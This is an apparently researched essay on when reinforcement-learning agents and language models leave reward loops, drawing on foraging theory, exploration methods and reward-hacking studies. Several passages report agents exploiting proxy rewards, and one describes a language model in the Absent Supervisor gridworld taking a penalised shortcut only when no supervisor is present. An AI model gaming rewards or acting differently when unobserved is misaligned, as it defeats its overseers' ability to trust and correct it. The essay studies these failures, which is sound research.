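Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and practise on its predictions as well as on real experience. In December 2025 Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that learning a world model causes agents to time their departures from patches well. They compared DreamerV2, which has a world model, with PPO and R2D2, which don't. The task was a two-dimensional game with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, again with reward falling by about 1 percent per step.

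With those distances, the theorem prescribes stays of about 24 to 40 steps. DreamerV2 came close to the prescribed number on all four maps, though it tended to overstay on at least three. PPO stayed so much longer that the prescribed number fell below the middle half of its stays on every map. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that anticipation, rather than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient leaving.

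The earlier experiment is the strongest evidence against this conclusion, because its agents had no world model and still came close to the discounted optimum. But Fonseca and colleagues trained their agents for only 1.5 million steps, one-eightieth as many, so their comparison may mainly show that DreamerV2 learns faster from limited experience.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers trained each algorithm three times and did not tune its settings. The algorithms also differ in much more than the world model. The researchers saved the policy with the highest-scoring training episode and tested it 25 times on each of the maps it had trained on. Repeated tests of a saved policy show how variable its behaviour is, but not whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

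Untuned settings can strongly affect these results. The paper gives a starting reward of 30 points per step, citing the earlier experiment, which used 1/30. Under the theorem, the optimal stay is the same either way, but learning algorithms can be sensitive to the size of rewards. DreamerV2 passed rewards through a function that flattens large values, so 30 points and 20 points would become nearly identical. Because DreamerV2 left at about the right time, its rewards were probably smaller than 30 or rescaled beforehand.

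A larger problem is that the researchers calculated the best stay from the distance on the map, assuming one square per step. DreamerV2 went fairly directly from patch to patch, but PPO wandered. If an agent takes 30 steps to cover three squares, its best stay is about 69 steps, not 24. Some of PPO's apparent overstaying may have been a sensible response to its poor navigation. That can't explain all of it, because PPO stayed longest on the map with the shortest trip, and its wandering got worse as the distance grew.

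Fonseca and colleagues also compared their agents with the undiscounted theorem, but leaving out discounting makes little difference. At DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995, it lengthens the best stay by only about half a step on the shortest map and two steps on the longest. Fonseca and colleagues don't give a discount factor for PPO, but even at 0.99 the increase would be under four steps, far too little to explain PPO's behaviour.

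PPO agents can do better than this when they have a memory and enough training. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places they had already found, preferring food patches where they had eaten less. They had no world model, but in large landscapes they did better when also trained to predict their own position. The researchers did not compare the agents' departure times with the marginal value theorem's predictions, so the results show memory and something like planning, but not whether the agents left patches at the right time.

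Agents in ForageWorld don't stay beside the lakes, even though the lakes never run dry. Their reward depends on keeping food, water, energy and health above half, so drinking more than that earns nothing extra. A source that never runs out can provide unlimited reward only if the reward function rewards every visit.

A theoretical paper from July 2026, *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, suggests that a model of the environment helps an agent find a good rule for when to leave. Kilpatrick and El Hady simulated foragers in a habitat with rich and poor patches. A forager that kept updating its beliefs about the patches collected 95 to 96 percent of what it could have earned by knowing each patch's type on arrival. One that learned when to leave from reward alone collected 74 to 80 percent. It fell behind because it had trouble finding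 a good rule, since the best possible rule without a model did almost as well as the forager with beliefs. This fits the idea that DreamerV2's advantage was speed.

The model also has to be roughly right. In these simulations, it helped only when the forager's estimate of the depletion rate was between about a quarter below the true rate and half above it. A forager that underestimated depletion too badly never left, because its condition for leaving was never met. A world model that is wrong about refill could presumably keep an agent in a loop in the same way.

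### Agents trained on average reward

All the agents above except the simulated foragers discount future reward. In *R-learning in actor-critic model…*, Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues (2020) compared discounting agents with agents trained by R-learning, which aims to maximize average reward. R-learning subtracts a running average of recent rewards from each new reward.

The task follows an experiment with mice in which a mouse could stay at a water port, where each drop was 20 percent smaller than the last, or run to another port that offered a full-sized drop. The first drop was always 12 microlitres in one session and always 18 in another. The mice left at a higher reward level in the richer session, as the theorem predicts, and both kinds of agent did the same.

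To tell the two methods apart, the researchers then drew the size of the first drop at random from 6, 12 and 18 microlitres at every switch. This kept the background rate the same throughout the session, so a forager following the theorem should always leave at the same reward level. The discounting agents did, but the mice and the R-learning agents left at a higher level after a large first drop. A large drop raises the running average, so the drops that follow look poor by comparison.

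Shuvaev and colleagues call this rule the leaky marginal value theorem. An agent following it leaves when the next reward would fall below an average that gives older rewards progressively less weight. The rule fitted the choices of seven mice better than the ordinary theorem did. In the fitted version, a reward loses half its weight after about five more rewards. Recordings of the mice's dopamine neurons could not distinguish between the two learning methods, because they produce almost identical error signals.

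The researchers also say that the leaky rule explains overstaying because the average falls along with the current reward, but their own formula for ports with a fixed first drop implies that the forager leaves slightly early. The loss from travel comes at the start of each visit, so it has the least weight in the average by the time of departure, which makes the average too high. If the first drop is 12 microlitres and travel is equivalent to losing 24, the forager takes about 4.9 drops per visit under the leaky rule and about 5.7 under the ordinary theorem.

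An agent trained on average reward may not follow the marginal value theorem if it estimates the average over too short a period. This could be a serious problem in an endless loop, because after enough circuits the running average contains only the loop's own reward. The next reward then never falls below the average, so the agent never meets the theorem's condition for leaving, even if there is a much better source elsewhere.

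### Language models that switch

Language models show something like patch-leaving when they search their own knowledge. When people list as many animals as they can, they tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, and then switch to another. Psychologists have explained this as foraging in memory. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, gave this task to five small open-weight models and looked for the same process in their activations.

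For four of the five models, Leckie and colleagues used a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is likely to produce. They counted how many of the top 25 words were unused animals from the current category. As this count fell, the model became more likely to switch categories. In three of the four models, the count predicted switching better than the number of animals in the category that the model had not yet named. The researchers could also make all five models switch more or less often by altering the models' internal activity. The work on foraging agents has no such causal test.

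The task has no reward for each animal and no penalty for switching, so it has no best time to leave. The models may also have learned the pattern from lists people wrote.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes an experiment closer to a patch-leaving decision. Language models played a game in which they filled fishing nets by accepting offers of animals and could abandon one net for another. OpenAI's GPT-5 stuck with its current net more than people did and filled fewer nets on average, although it chose the best option just as efficiently after a switch. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but also filled fewer nets, possibly because it chose worse options after giving one up. Poor results in such a task can therefore come from staying too long or from choosing badly after leaving.

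The two experiments show that language models can switch as a supply runs out and can also persist too long. They cannot test the leaving rule's calculation, because neither experiment trained the models on the task's rewards and so there is no discount factor to put into the rule.

### The experiment that is missing

The calculation has worked best where patches run down, so that staying becomes steadily less rewarding. The agents also sampled the alternative often. At their average pace, those in the two-patch world made about 20 trips per episode. The researchers wanted the agents to collect the reward, so an agent that earned more was also doing better at the intended task. None of the agents faced an unintended loop beside a distant goal.

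Two theoretical models come closer. In one, by Kilpatrick and El Hady, patches at fixed locations refill after the forager leaves. As refill gets faster, a reward-maximising forager settles on a circuit of a few rich patches and stops looking for others. With ten patches, four of them rich, it would see on average only 22 percent of the ten at the fastest refill rates. Random variation in visit length sometimes makes it leave the circuit and explore again. However, this forager knows the refill rate and where the patches are, and its world has no final goal.

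*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) has almost the right layout for this question. An agent knows of a nearby reward that never runs down, and an undiscovered reward lies some distance away. The model includes travel and a discount factor, but its agents follow a fixed movement rule with a set exploration rate. They don't learn a policy from reward, so the model can't show what training would produce.

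A suitable experiment could be quite small. Put an agent beside a ring of targets at one end of a corridor, with a goal worth 500 points at the other end and no reward in between. Then vary four things independently:

- refill, so that the ring pays either 1 point per step or 1 point every fourth step;
- distance to the goal, either 20 or 100 steps;
- the discount factor, set at 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999;
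- the type of goal, which either ends the episode or returns the agent to the start to earn the reward again.

The formulas for steady loops give a prediction for every combination.

| Goal | Distance (steps) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the episode | 20 | Leave | Leave | Stay if refill is fast, leave if slow |
| Ends the episode | 100 | Stay | Leave | Stay if refill is fast, leave if slow |
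| Can be reached again | 20 | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Can be reached again | 100 | Stay | Leave | Leave |

In the second row, with fast refill and a terminal goal 100 steps away, an agent should loop at the lowest and highest discount factors and leave at the middle one. This is the most distinctive pattern because neither a general tendency to get stuck nor a general tendency for patient agents to do better would produce it. In every combination, the goal's reward differs from the threshold by a factor of at least 1.6, so small errors in an agent's value estimates should not change the result.

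A version in which the ring depletes and never refills would connect the experiment to the existing work. In that version, the agent should eventually leave in all 12 combinations of distance, discount factor and goal. If it leaves that ring but stays at one that refills, with everything else equal, it stays because of the refilling.

The episodes would need to be long, and the learning algorithm would have to treat the time limit as an interruption rather than a real ending. Otherwise the highest discount factor would be tested against a shorter future than the formula assumes. The researchers should also report how many training runs end in leaving and how many in looping, because the average length of stay would mean little when the choice is between leaving at once and never leaving.

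Half the runs should begin some training episodes near the goal, so that those agents often collect its reward, and the other half should always begin at the ring. If agents with experience of the goal follow the table and the others loop even where they should leave, the calculation is right about the best policy but training has failed to find it. If experienced agents also loop in those cases, failure to discover the goal can't be the whole explanation, and there may be a problem with the calculation or with how the algorithm learns values. Comparing DreamerV2 with a model-free algorithm, given equal tuning and experience, would also show whether a world model helps when the reward never runs down. In the 2025 experiment, DreamerV2 simulated only 15 steps ahead during training, which was enough to cross the widest gap between patches there but far too few to reach a goal 100 steps away.

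## When training never finds the distant goal

In the most extreme discovery failures, the goal would earn more than the loop, but the agent never reaches it in training, so the goal's reward never affects what the agent learns. Raising that reward from 500 points to 5 million would not change a training run with the same random seed.

### How a loop takes hold

Suppose a corridor has a ring of targets at one end, which yields 1 point per step, and a goal at the other. An untrained agent beside the ring moves mostly at random and hits some targets. Training makes the moves that led to those points more likely, so the agent hits more targets in later episodes, which reinforces the same moves further.

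An agent that walks five steps down the corridor and turns back misses about 10 points. Many algorithms compare each episode's return with an average and make the actions in a below-average episode less likely. They therefore discourage unfinished trips, even though a longer trip in the same direction would have reached the goal.

Even a mild preference for the ring makes the goal almost unreachable. The table gives the average number of steps from the ring to the goal for an agent that steps forwards or backwards at random, with a fixed chance of stepping back.

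| Chance of stepping back | Goal 20 steps away | Goal 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 10,100 |
| 55% | 2,800 | 29 billion |
| 60% | 50,000 | 6 billion billion |

For comparison, Wispinski and colleagues trained each of their foraging agents for 120 million steps.

Q-learning has a related problem. Each update moves the estimated value of an action towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. If all estimates start at zero, those in the corridor stay at zero however often the agent walks partway along it, because it finds no reward and the next estimate is also zero. Meanwhile, at γ = 0.99, the estimates in the ring climb towards 100. The first arrival at the goal raises only the estimate for the final step, and the next arrival can raise the one before it. In the simplest version, the value of a goal 100 steps away therefore reaches the start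 of the corridor only after 100 successful trips. Replaying stored experience speeds this up, but only after the agent has reached the goal once.

The forager in the marginal value theorem doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows the background rate from the start and every trip ends at another patch. Even a forager that had to learn the rate would do so while feeding, because its patch runs down and it has a reason to leave and sample others, unlike an agent in a loop that refills.

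### How rare a success can be

Suppose reaching the goal takes ten specific moves in a row, with four options at each step. Random moves succeed with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million tries. A simulated agent can make a million tries in about ten million steps, so it may well succeed. With 20 moves, the chance per try is about one in a trillion.

These figures are for an agent that has not yet learned to loop. Suppose training has made the looping move 90 percent likely at the start of the path, with the other three moves sharing the remaining 10 percent. The chance of the ten-move sequence then falls to one in 8 million. A neural network may also favor the looping move in similar-looking states. If it does so just as strongly at every step of the path, the chance is about one in 600 trillion. Many tasks are easier than this, since several routes lead to the goal and a wrong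 move can be undone.

Developers often train language models by having them make several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task and comparing the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of language models trained as agents, give the formula for one such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The advantage of a rollout with reward R is

A = (R − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

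Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every rollout in the group loops and earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Suppose each rollout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the goal. The chance that a group of four contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999⁴, or about 1 in 2,500. With 16 rollouts, the group size in RAGEN, it is about 1 in 625. RAGEN's longest runs had 200 rounds of 128 rollouts, enough to expect two or three successes if the chance stayed the same.

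When one rollout in a group of four succeeds and the other three earn equal rewards, the successful rollout's advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so these numbers are the same whether the goal's reward is slightly larger than the loop's or a million times larger. With this method, a bigger reward for the goal therefore doesn't help the model find it or give a single success more weight.

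### RiverSwim

Researchers have long used the RiverSwim problem to test whether an algorithm can get past a modest reward nearby. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) describes it as a row of six states in a river, with the agent starting near the downstream end. Swimming with the current always works, and doing so at the last state downstream earns the agent 5 units each time. Swimming against the current usually leaves the agent in place, sometimes moves it one state upstream, and occasionally lets it slip back. Reaching the far upstream end earns 10,000 units.

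Suppose a stroke upstream moves the agent forward 30 percent of the time and back 10 percent of the time. An agent that always swims upstream then gets from one end to the other in about 23 steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Strehl and Littman used, a reward of 10,000 that far away is worth about 3,000. Staying downstream forever is worth only 100, so leaving is clearly better.

An agent that chooses its direction at random needs about 2,260 steps to make the same journey. Once the agent has learned to swim downstream, it is commonly kept exploring with ε-greedy exploration, which makes it take a random action some of the time. If 10 percent of its actions are random, the journey takes about 1.1 billion steps on average, compared with the 5,000 steps in Strehl and Littman's comparison.

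They report that a simple algorithm with ε-greedy exploration fails to learn quickly in RiverSwim, but the four algorithms they compared all found the large reward. Each of the four treats unfamiliar actions as promising and plans a series of moves to try them. One of them, R-Max, assumes an action gives the maximum reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times, 16 in the version that did best in RiverSwim. In foraging terms, such an agent starts by overestimating the rewards in other patches and corrects its estimate by visiting them.

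In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) tested a method that repeatedly picks states at random and moves their estimated values towards a fixed baseline. Experience keeps correcting the estimates for states the agent visits, while those for neglected states drift to the baseline. If the baseline is high, a neglected state's estimated value rises the longer the agent stays away, like a refilling patch. This helped agents explore in RiverSwim and two other hard tests. However, the method needs a way to generate valid states, which is difficult when the agent sees images.

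### Novelty bonuses

Another way to draw an agent out of a loop is to add reward for going somewhere new. One of Strehl and Littman's algorithms increases the estimated reward for each action by

β/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 point after the first try, 0.1 after the hundredth and 0.01 after the ten-thousandth. Novelty thus resembles food in a patch, since each visit leaves less for the next.

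If the loop gives r points per step, the bonus for a step in the corridor exceeds r only until N reaches (β/r)². When r = 1, the bonus stays above the loop's reward for about 100 visits if β = 10, but never exceeds it if β = 1. Strehl and Littman prove that, with a suitable β, their algorithm is very likely to act almost optimally in all but a limited number of steps. That limit grows with the number of states, and the algorithm has to count visits to each state separately, so it isn't practical for a video game with millions of possible screens.

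Methods for larger problems estimate novelty less directly, and the novelty reward can run out before the agent reaches the goal. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward "nearly always a consumable resource" and describes two ways it can fail. One is detachment. For example, an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of one, then happens to switch to the other and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the first maze is still novel, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the way there and may have forgotten the route.

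Derailment happens when an agent tries to return to a promising place but random exploratory moves knock it off course. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the agent completes the trip 37 percent of the time. At 5 percent per step, it completes the trip less than 1 percent of the time.

A bonus added to stop one loop can also fail by creating another if the bonus never runs out. For the agent that watched animated water and flowers in Pokémon, the bonus worked like a patch with a constant rate of reward.

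*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap in tasks where the agent can't always see its reward, for instance because a human supervisor has gone home. The algorithm counts only the tries on which it sees the reward. If a reward is never visible, the count stays at zero, the bonus doesn't shrink and the agent keeps trying forever. The researchers fix this by having the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. This could make the agent give up on rewards that are merely hard to see, so a second exploration process makes it try those often enough first.

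### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid detachment and derailment. It keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and the best route found to each. It picks one of these places, returns there without exploring on the way, explores from there and adds anything new to the archive. The 2019 version recognises places in a video game by shrinking the screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and treating matching images as the same place. It returns to a place by loading a saved game state.

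Saving progress greatly reduces the number of tries. On the earlier path of ten specific moves, assuming that wrong moves lead nowhere new, an agent that always resumes from the furthest point it has reached needs four tries per move on average, or 40 in all. If it picks a saved point at random each time and tries one move from there, it needs about 220. If it starts from the beginning each time, it needs about a million.

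In the 2010s, Montezuma's Revenge was a standard hard case for exploration. To get the first reward, the player has to climb ladders, jump across platforms and dodge an enemy to reach a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an agent with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames. Pitfall was even harder, because rewards are rare and many actions lose points. Agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. This loop earned them nothing, but every departure from it that they sampled was worse.

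Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report these average scores for an improved version:

| Game | Previous best | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with added game knowledge | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 102,571 | 6,463 |

The added knowledge consisted of such details as the player's position and room number, which the method used to tell places apart.

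They also tested a simulated robot arm that earned reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO, a standard algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus based on visit counts also found none, although it used the same definition of a place as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore spent exploring. This is good evidence that the gain came from returning to a place before exploring from it, not just from a better measure of novelty.

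Loading saved states produces a sequence of moves that works once, but not a policy that can cope with small disturbances. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, in which the agent learns from the successful sequences as if they were human demonstrations. For the Atari games, this phase used a version of the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a demonstration, where a few moves bring success, and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves. If success takes two correct moves with four options each, a random agent has a 1 in 16 chance of making both, so it soon reaches the reward. After the second phase, the robot succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

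Designers can also choose starting points by hand. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, found agents pacing between two tiles in Pokémon Red to collect small rewards for movement. They split the opening of the game into three tasks and trained an agent on each, starting from a saved state. The agents left the house in about 65 percent of episodes, reached the tall grass in about 60 percent and won the first battle in about half. Mudireddy and Patibandla did not compare this with training from the start of the game, and they also penalised repeated visits, so the results don't show how much the starting points helped.

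Like any other form of exploration, these methods should not be expected to end a reward-optimal loop.

### Language models that stop exploring

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a random agent, but that knowledge can narrow what it tries. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO with groups of four to train models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on text versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. They conclude that in several environments, including the Boat Race, the models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and settled on it before trying anything better.

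The clearest failure to find the goal came in Island Navigation, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models headed for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Entering the water ends the episode, so a model that drowned quickly incurred fewer step penalties than one that wandered. With no successful rollout for comparison, GRPO reinforced drowning. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum, but this result was not consistent across runs.

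Çağatan and Zhao give the same explanation for the Absent Supervisor environment, but the evidence here is weaker. The environment penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. With no supervisor, the shortcut earns more training reward than the safe route, so training would not favour the safe route even if a model found it. A prompt urging the model to consider unexplored areas increased exploration at first, but the model still settled on the shortcut, as one would expect if the shortcut already earned the most reward.

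The researchers also tried rewarding randomness in the model's choice of words. A small bonus changed nothing in the environments where training had failed, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Varying individual words is a poor way to explore a long path, because the model has to follow an unusual plan for many steps.

RAGEN describes a broader loss of exploration, which Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. They trained small models on tasks such as choosing between slot-machine arms and crossing a slippery frozen lake. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases, and their performance collapsed in several tasks. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes the trap as self-reinforcing, with models abandoning exploration for conservative outputs that earn short-term reward.

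The spread of rewards often gave early warning of a collapse. With PPO on the frozen lake, the standard deviation dropped sharply at training step 40, while the average reward did not collapse until step 90. An exploit loop would be harder to spot from the average, since its reward can stay high indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the tasks where rewards varied most between rollouts. On the frozen lake, keeping the top 75 percent of tasks extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top half prevented collapse. But this filter can't help the agent find a goal it never reaches. If every rollout on a task misses the goal and earns the same reward, the variation is zero and the filter drops the task.

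Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAGEN-2* why training on tasks with little variation in reward can harm a model. Training usually includes terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and its output varied, whatever the task. When rewards hardly differ, these terms dominate the update, and the model may then produce varied text that has little to do with the problem it was given. The researchers call this template collapse, and found that entropy, the usual measure of randomness in a model's output, doesn't reveal it.

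They instead measured how well a piece of reasoning could be matched to the problem that produced it. This measure correlated with final performance at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. High entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploring. A looping agent could likewise vary its path around the ring without entering the corridor.

### Habits and decisions

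In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained policies do not generally pursue reward. The training algorithm uses reward to change the policy, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to carry it to the bin. Neither requires the agent to think about or value reward.

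Turner also objected to relying on proofs that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy. These proofs typically require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner gave the example of drugs that would be extremely rewarding but are on the other side of the world. A learner that met the proofs' conditions would eventually travel there and take them, but a person who never tries them doesn't acquire the habit. Similarly, an agent that never reaches the end of the corridor doesn't learn to seek the reward there.

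If Turner is right, it can be misleading to say that a looping agent has decided to stay. Under the leaving rule, an agent decides by comparing the loop's reward with the value of leaving, but a policy may circle simply because points followed circling during training. Turner's argument mainly concerned algorithms that adjust the policy directly and have no world model. A Q-learning agent does compare estimated values, although its estimate for the corridor may be wrong, and an agent with a world model may compare predicted outcomes.

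Turner has since said that language models are more likely to pursue reward than the 2022 argument implied, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. But Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward their main aim, and distinguishes having that aim from finding unintended ways to earn reward. Exploit loops are unintended ways to earn reward, so they are not evidence that an agent values reward for its own sake.

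Defenders of the foraging account can reply that optimality predicts the behaviour that long training produces, however the policy works internally. If training keeps sampling both the loop and the goal, its updates favour the one with the higher return. The average stay of Wispinski and colleagues' agents was within one step of the optimum, although nobody had programmed the leaving rule into them. Ecologists likewise use the marginal value theorem without assuming that a bird solves equations.

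The reply holds when the agent samples both options often, as those agents did. When the agent rarely samples one of them, "long" may mean longer than anyone can train, as with the 1.1 billion steps in RiverSwim. So a designer predicting what an agent will do also needs to know how often it reached the goal in training.

Habits and decisions may also lead to different behaviour after training stops. If someone removed the targets from the CoastRunners lagoon, a forager that tracked its rate of gain would soon leave, but a boat with a fixed habit of turning left there might keep circling.

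## Finding out why an agent loops: the Boat Race case

A reward-optimal loop and a discovery failure can look identical but need different remedies. A few tests can usually distinguish them. Researchers have trained agents on the Boat Race gridworld since 2017, and their results show how these tests work and how a published diagnosis can be wrong.

### Scoring a run to the goal

The easiest test requires no training. The designer writes a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the loop to the goal, scores it with the proxy reward, and compares that score with the score for staying in the loop. Both scores should use the agent's discount factor and the rewards the agent receives after any clipping or rescaling.

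Comparing final scores can give the wrong answer about whether an agent should keep looping. Suppose a loop yields 1 point per step, a terminal goal worth 300 points is 100 steps away, and episodes last 1,000 steps. Looping throughout scores 1,000 and going to the goal scores 300. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 100 and going to the goal is worth about 110, so the agent would do better by leaving.

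If a scripted run earns more reward than the loop, the loop isn't optimal. If it earns less, another route might still earn more, so the designer should try others, including plans that loop for a while and leave late. If nobody can write a script, a person can play instead. The designer could also train a second agent directly on the intended goal and score its runs.

### Changing the training conditions

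If the scripted run earns more, the designer can start some training episodes near the goal, as in the proposed corridor experiment, then start the agent in the loop and see whether it leaves. If it does, it had been looping because it lacked experience of the goal.

Reaching the goal from a nearby start is much weaker evidence. Suppose the goal is worth 150 points and lies 100 steps from a loop that yields 1 point per step. At γ = 0.99, an agent halfway between them should go to the goal, because from there the goal is worth 91 discounted points and the loop is worth 61. An agent already in the loop should stay, because the loop is then worth 100 points and the goal only 55.

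An agent that keeps looping even after often reaching a goal with a higher reward may be estimating values badly. Leike and colleagues, for instance, set a cap of 50 points on the value estimates of their Rainbow agent, which uses an improved form of Q-learning. Under such a cap, a loop worth 100 points and a goal worth 110 would look equally good to the agent.

The designer can also change the refill rate, the distance to the goal or the discount factor, but must train the agent further after each change, because a fixed policy can't respond to a reward it doesn't observe. For a terminal goal worth 200 points at a distance of 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 should leave once the loop yields less than 0.73 points per step. If slowing the refill makes the agent leave near that point, the calculation describes its behavior well. If the agent still loops at 0.1 points per step, it probably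 hasn't learned what the goal is worth.

The effect of distance is harder to interpret. Moving the goal closer raises its discounted value but also makes the agent more likely to reach it by chance, so both kinds of loop should become rarer. Varying the discount factor gives a more distinctive result when the goal is terminal, because the agent should then leave the loop only at intermediate values.

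### Longer training and stronger learners

If an agent loops because it hasn't found a more rewarding behavior, longer training or better exploration should make the loop less likely. A loop that earns the most reward possible should persist, and a stronger learner may find one that a weaker learner missed.

The best-known evidence on stronger learners is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, mainly varying the size of the agents' networks. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents obtained less of the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little.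 Larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether, so highway traffic never had to slow down.

Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a reward is sound. But greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally survived longer and so scored higher. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while they kept collecting the survival reward.

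None of these environments offers a choice between a loop and a distant goal. Pan and colleagues do mention an earlier report of agents that looped for small repeated rewards in other Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist). They describe the loops as sub-optimal and list them as reward hacking. If a loop earns less than the agent could get elsewhere, it may be a discovery failure, in which case a stronger learner should escape it.

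Later results from Çağatan and Zhao fit both predictions, though they come from few training runs. The only run that learned to reach the goal in Island Navigation used the largest model. In Absent Supervisor, the supervisor who penalises the shortcut is present in half the episodes, so a model that always takes the shortcut can average at most 32 points of training reward. The best policy takes the shortcut only when unsupervised and averages 44.

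Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 points, while the 14-billion-parameter run reached about 40. The larger model must therefore have taken the safe route in most supervised episodes. Its hidden score, which always counts the penalty, was about 15 points lower than its training reward, as one would expect if it still took the shortcut in unsupervised episodes, where the shortcut earned more reward.

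The table summarises what to expect from each kind of loop.

| Test | Reward-optimal loop | Discovery failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score a run from the loop to the goal | It earns no more than looping | It earns more than looping |
| Start some training episodes near the goal | The agent still stays when it starts in the loop | The agent leaves the loop |
| Slow the refill and retrain | The agent leaves near the calculated threshold, if it has experience of the goal | The agent keeps looping far below the threshold |
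| Train longer or use a stronger learner | The loop persists | The agent becomes more likely to leave |

An agent can have both problems at once. It may never have reached the goal, and the goal's reward may also be too small to make going there worthwhile. In that case, improving only the reward or only the exploration won't be enough.

### Why laps and loops tie

The Boat Race track has eight tiles around a central wall, four plain corners alternating with four arrow tiles. The agent starts on a corner. It loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 when it enters an arrow tile clockwise, for a net gain of 2. The designers evaluate the agent with a hidden score that adds a point for each clockwise move and subtracts one for each counterclockwise move.

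| Behaviour | Reward at each of eight steps | Total reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lap | +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1 | 4 | 8 |
| Back and forth on one arrow tile | +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1 | 4 | 0 |

Leike and colleagues published their code with a scripted run that completes twelve and a half laps in 100 steps, earning 50 points of proxy reward and a hidden score of 100. Going back and forth for 100 steps also earns 50 points of proxy reward, but the hidden score is 0. They acknowledge in a code comment that other solutions get the same reward as going round the track.

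Laps and the back-and-forth loop give the same reward at every step, so their returns are equal for any discount factor and time limit. No other behavior earns more, because the agent can enter an arrow tile only from a corner and so can collect the 3 points at most every second step.

The tie also explains why a reward-maximising agent is unlikely to complete laps by luck. From an arrow tile, stepping forward and stepping back give the same reward and lead to equally valuable corners. A deterministic policy without memory fixes this choice once for each of the four arrow tiles, so 2⁴ = 16 such policies earn the maximum. Only the policy that always steps forward completes laps. The other 15 end up stepping on and off one arrow tile, with a hidden score of at most 6. An agent that chose at random each time it reached an arrow tile would also earn the maximum and cover about three laps in 50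 steps.

The back-and-forth loop is therefore only just reward-optimal. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling scored more than completing the course normally. The gridworld would resemble CoastRunners more closely with one extra plain tile between arrows. A lap would then collect 3 points every three steps, just enough to offset the movement penalty, while the back-and-forth loop would still gain half a point per step.

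A tie between the loop and laps makes most of the tests uninformative. Changing the discount factor or the starting position can't make laps more attractive than the loop. An agent has no reason to switch from either behaviour to the other, even if it is a stronger learner. The behaviour it settles on will depend on chance, on how it behaved before training, and on anything in the training objective besides the reward.

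### What trained agents do

Agents trained on the proxy have still tended to loop. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds. After they dropped the worst quarter of the runs, both algorithms earned high reward by going back and forth instead of finishing the race.

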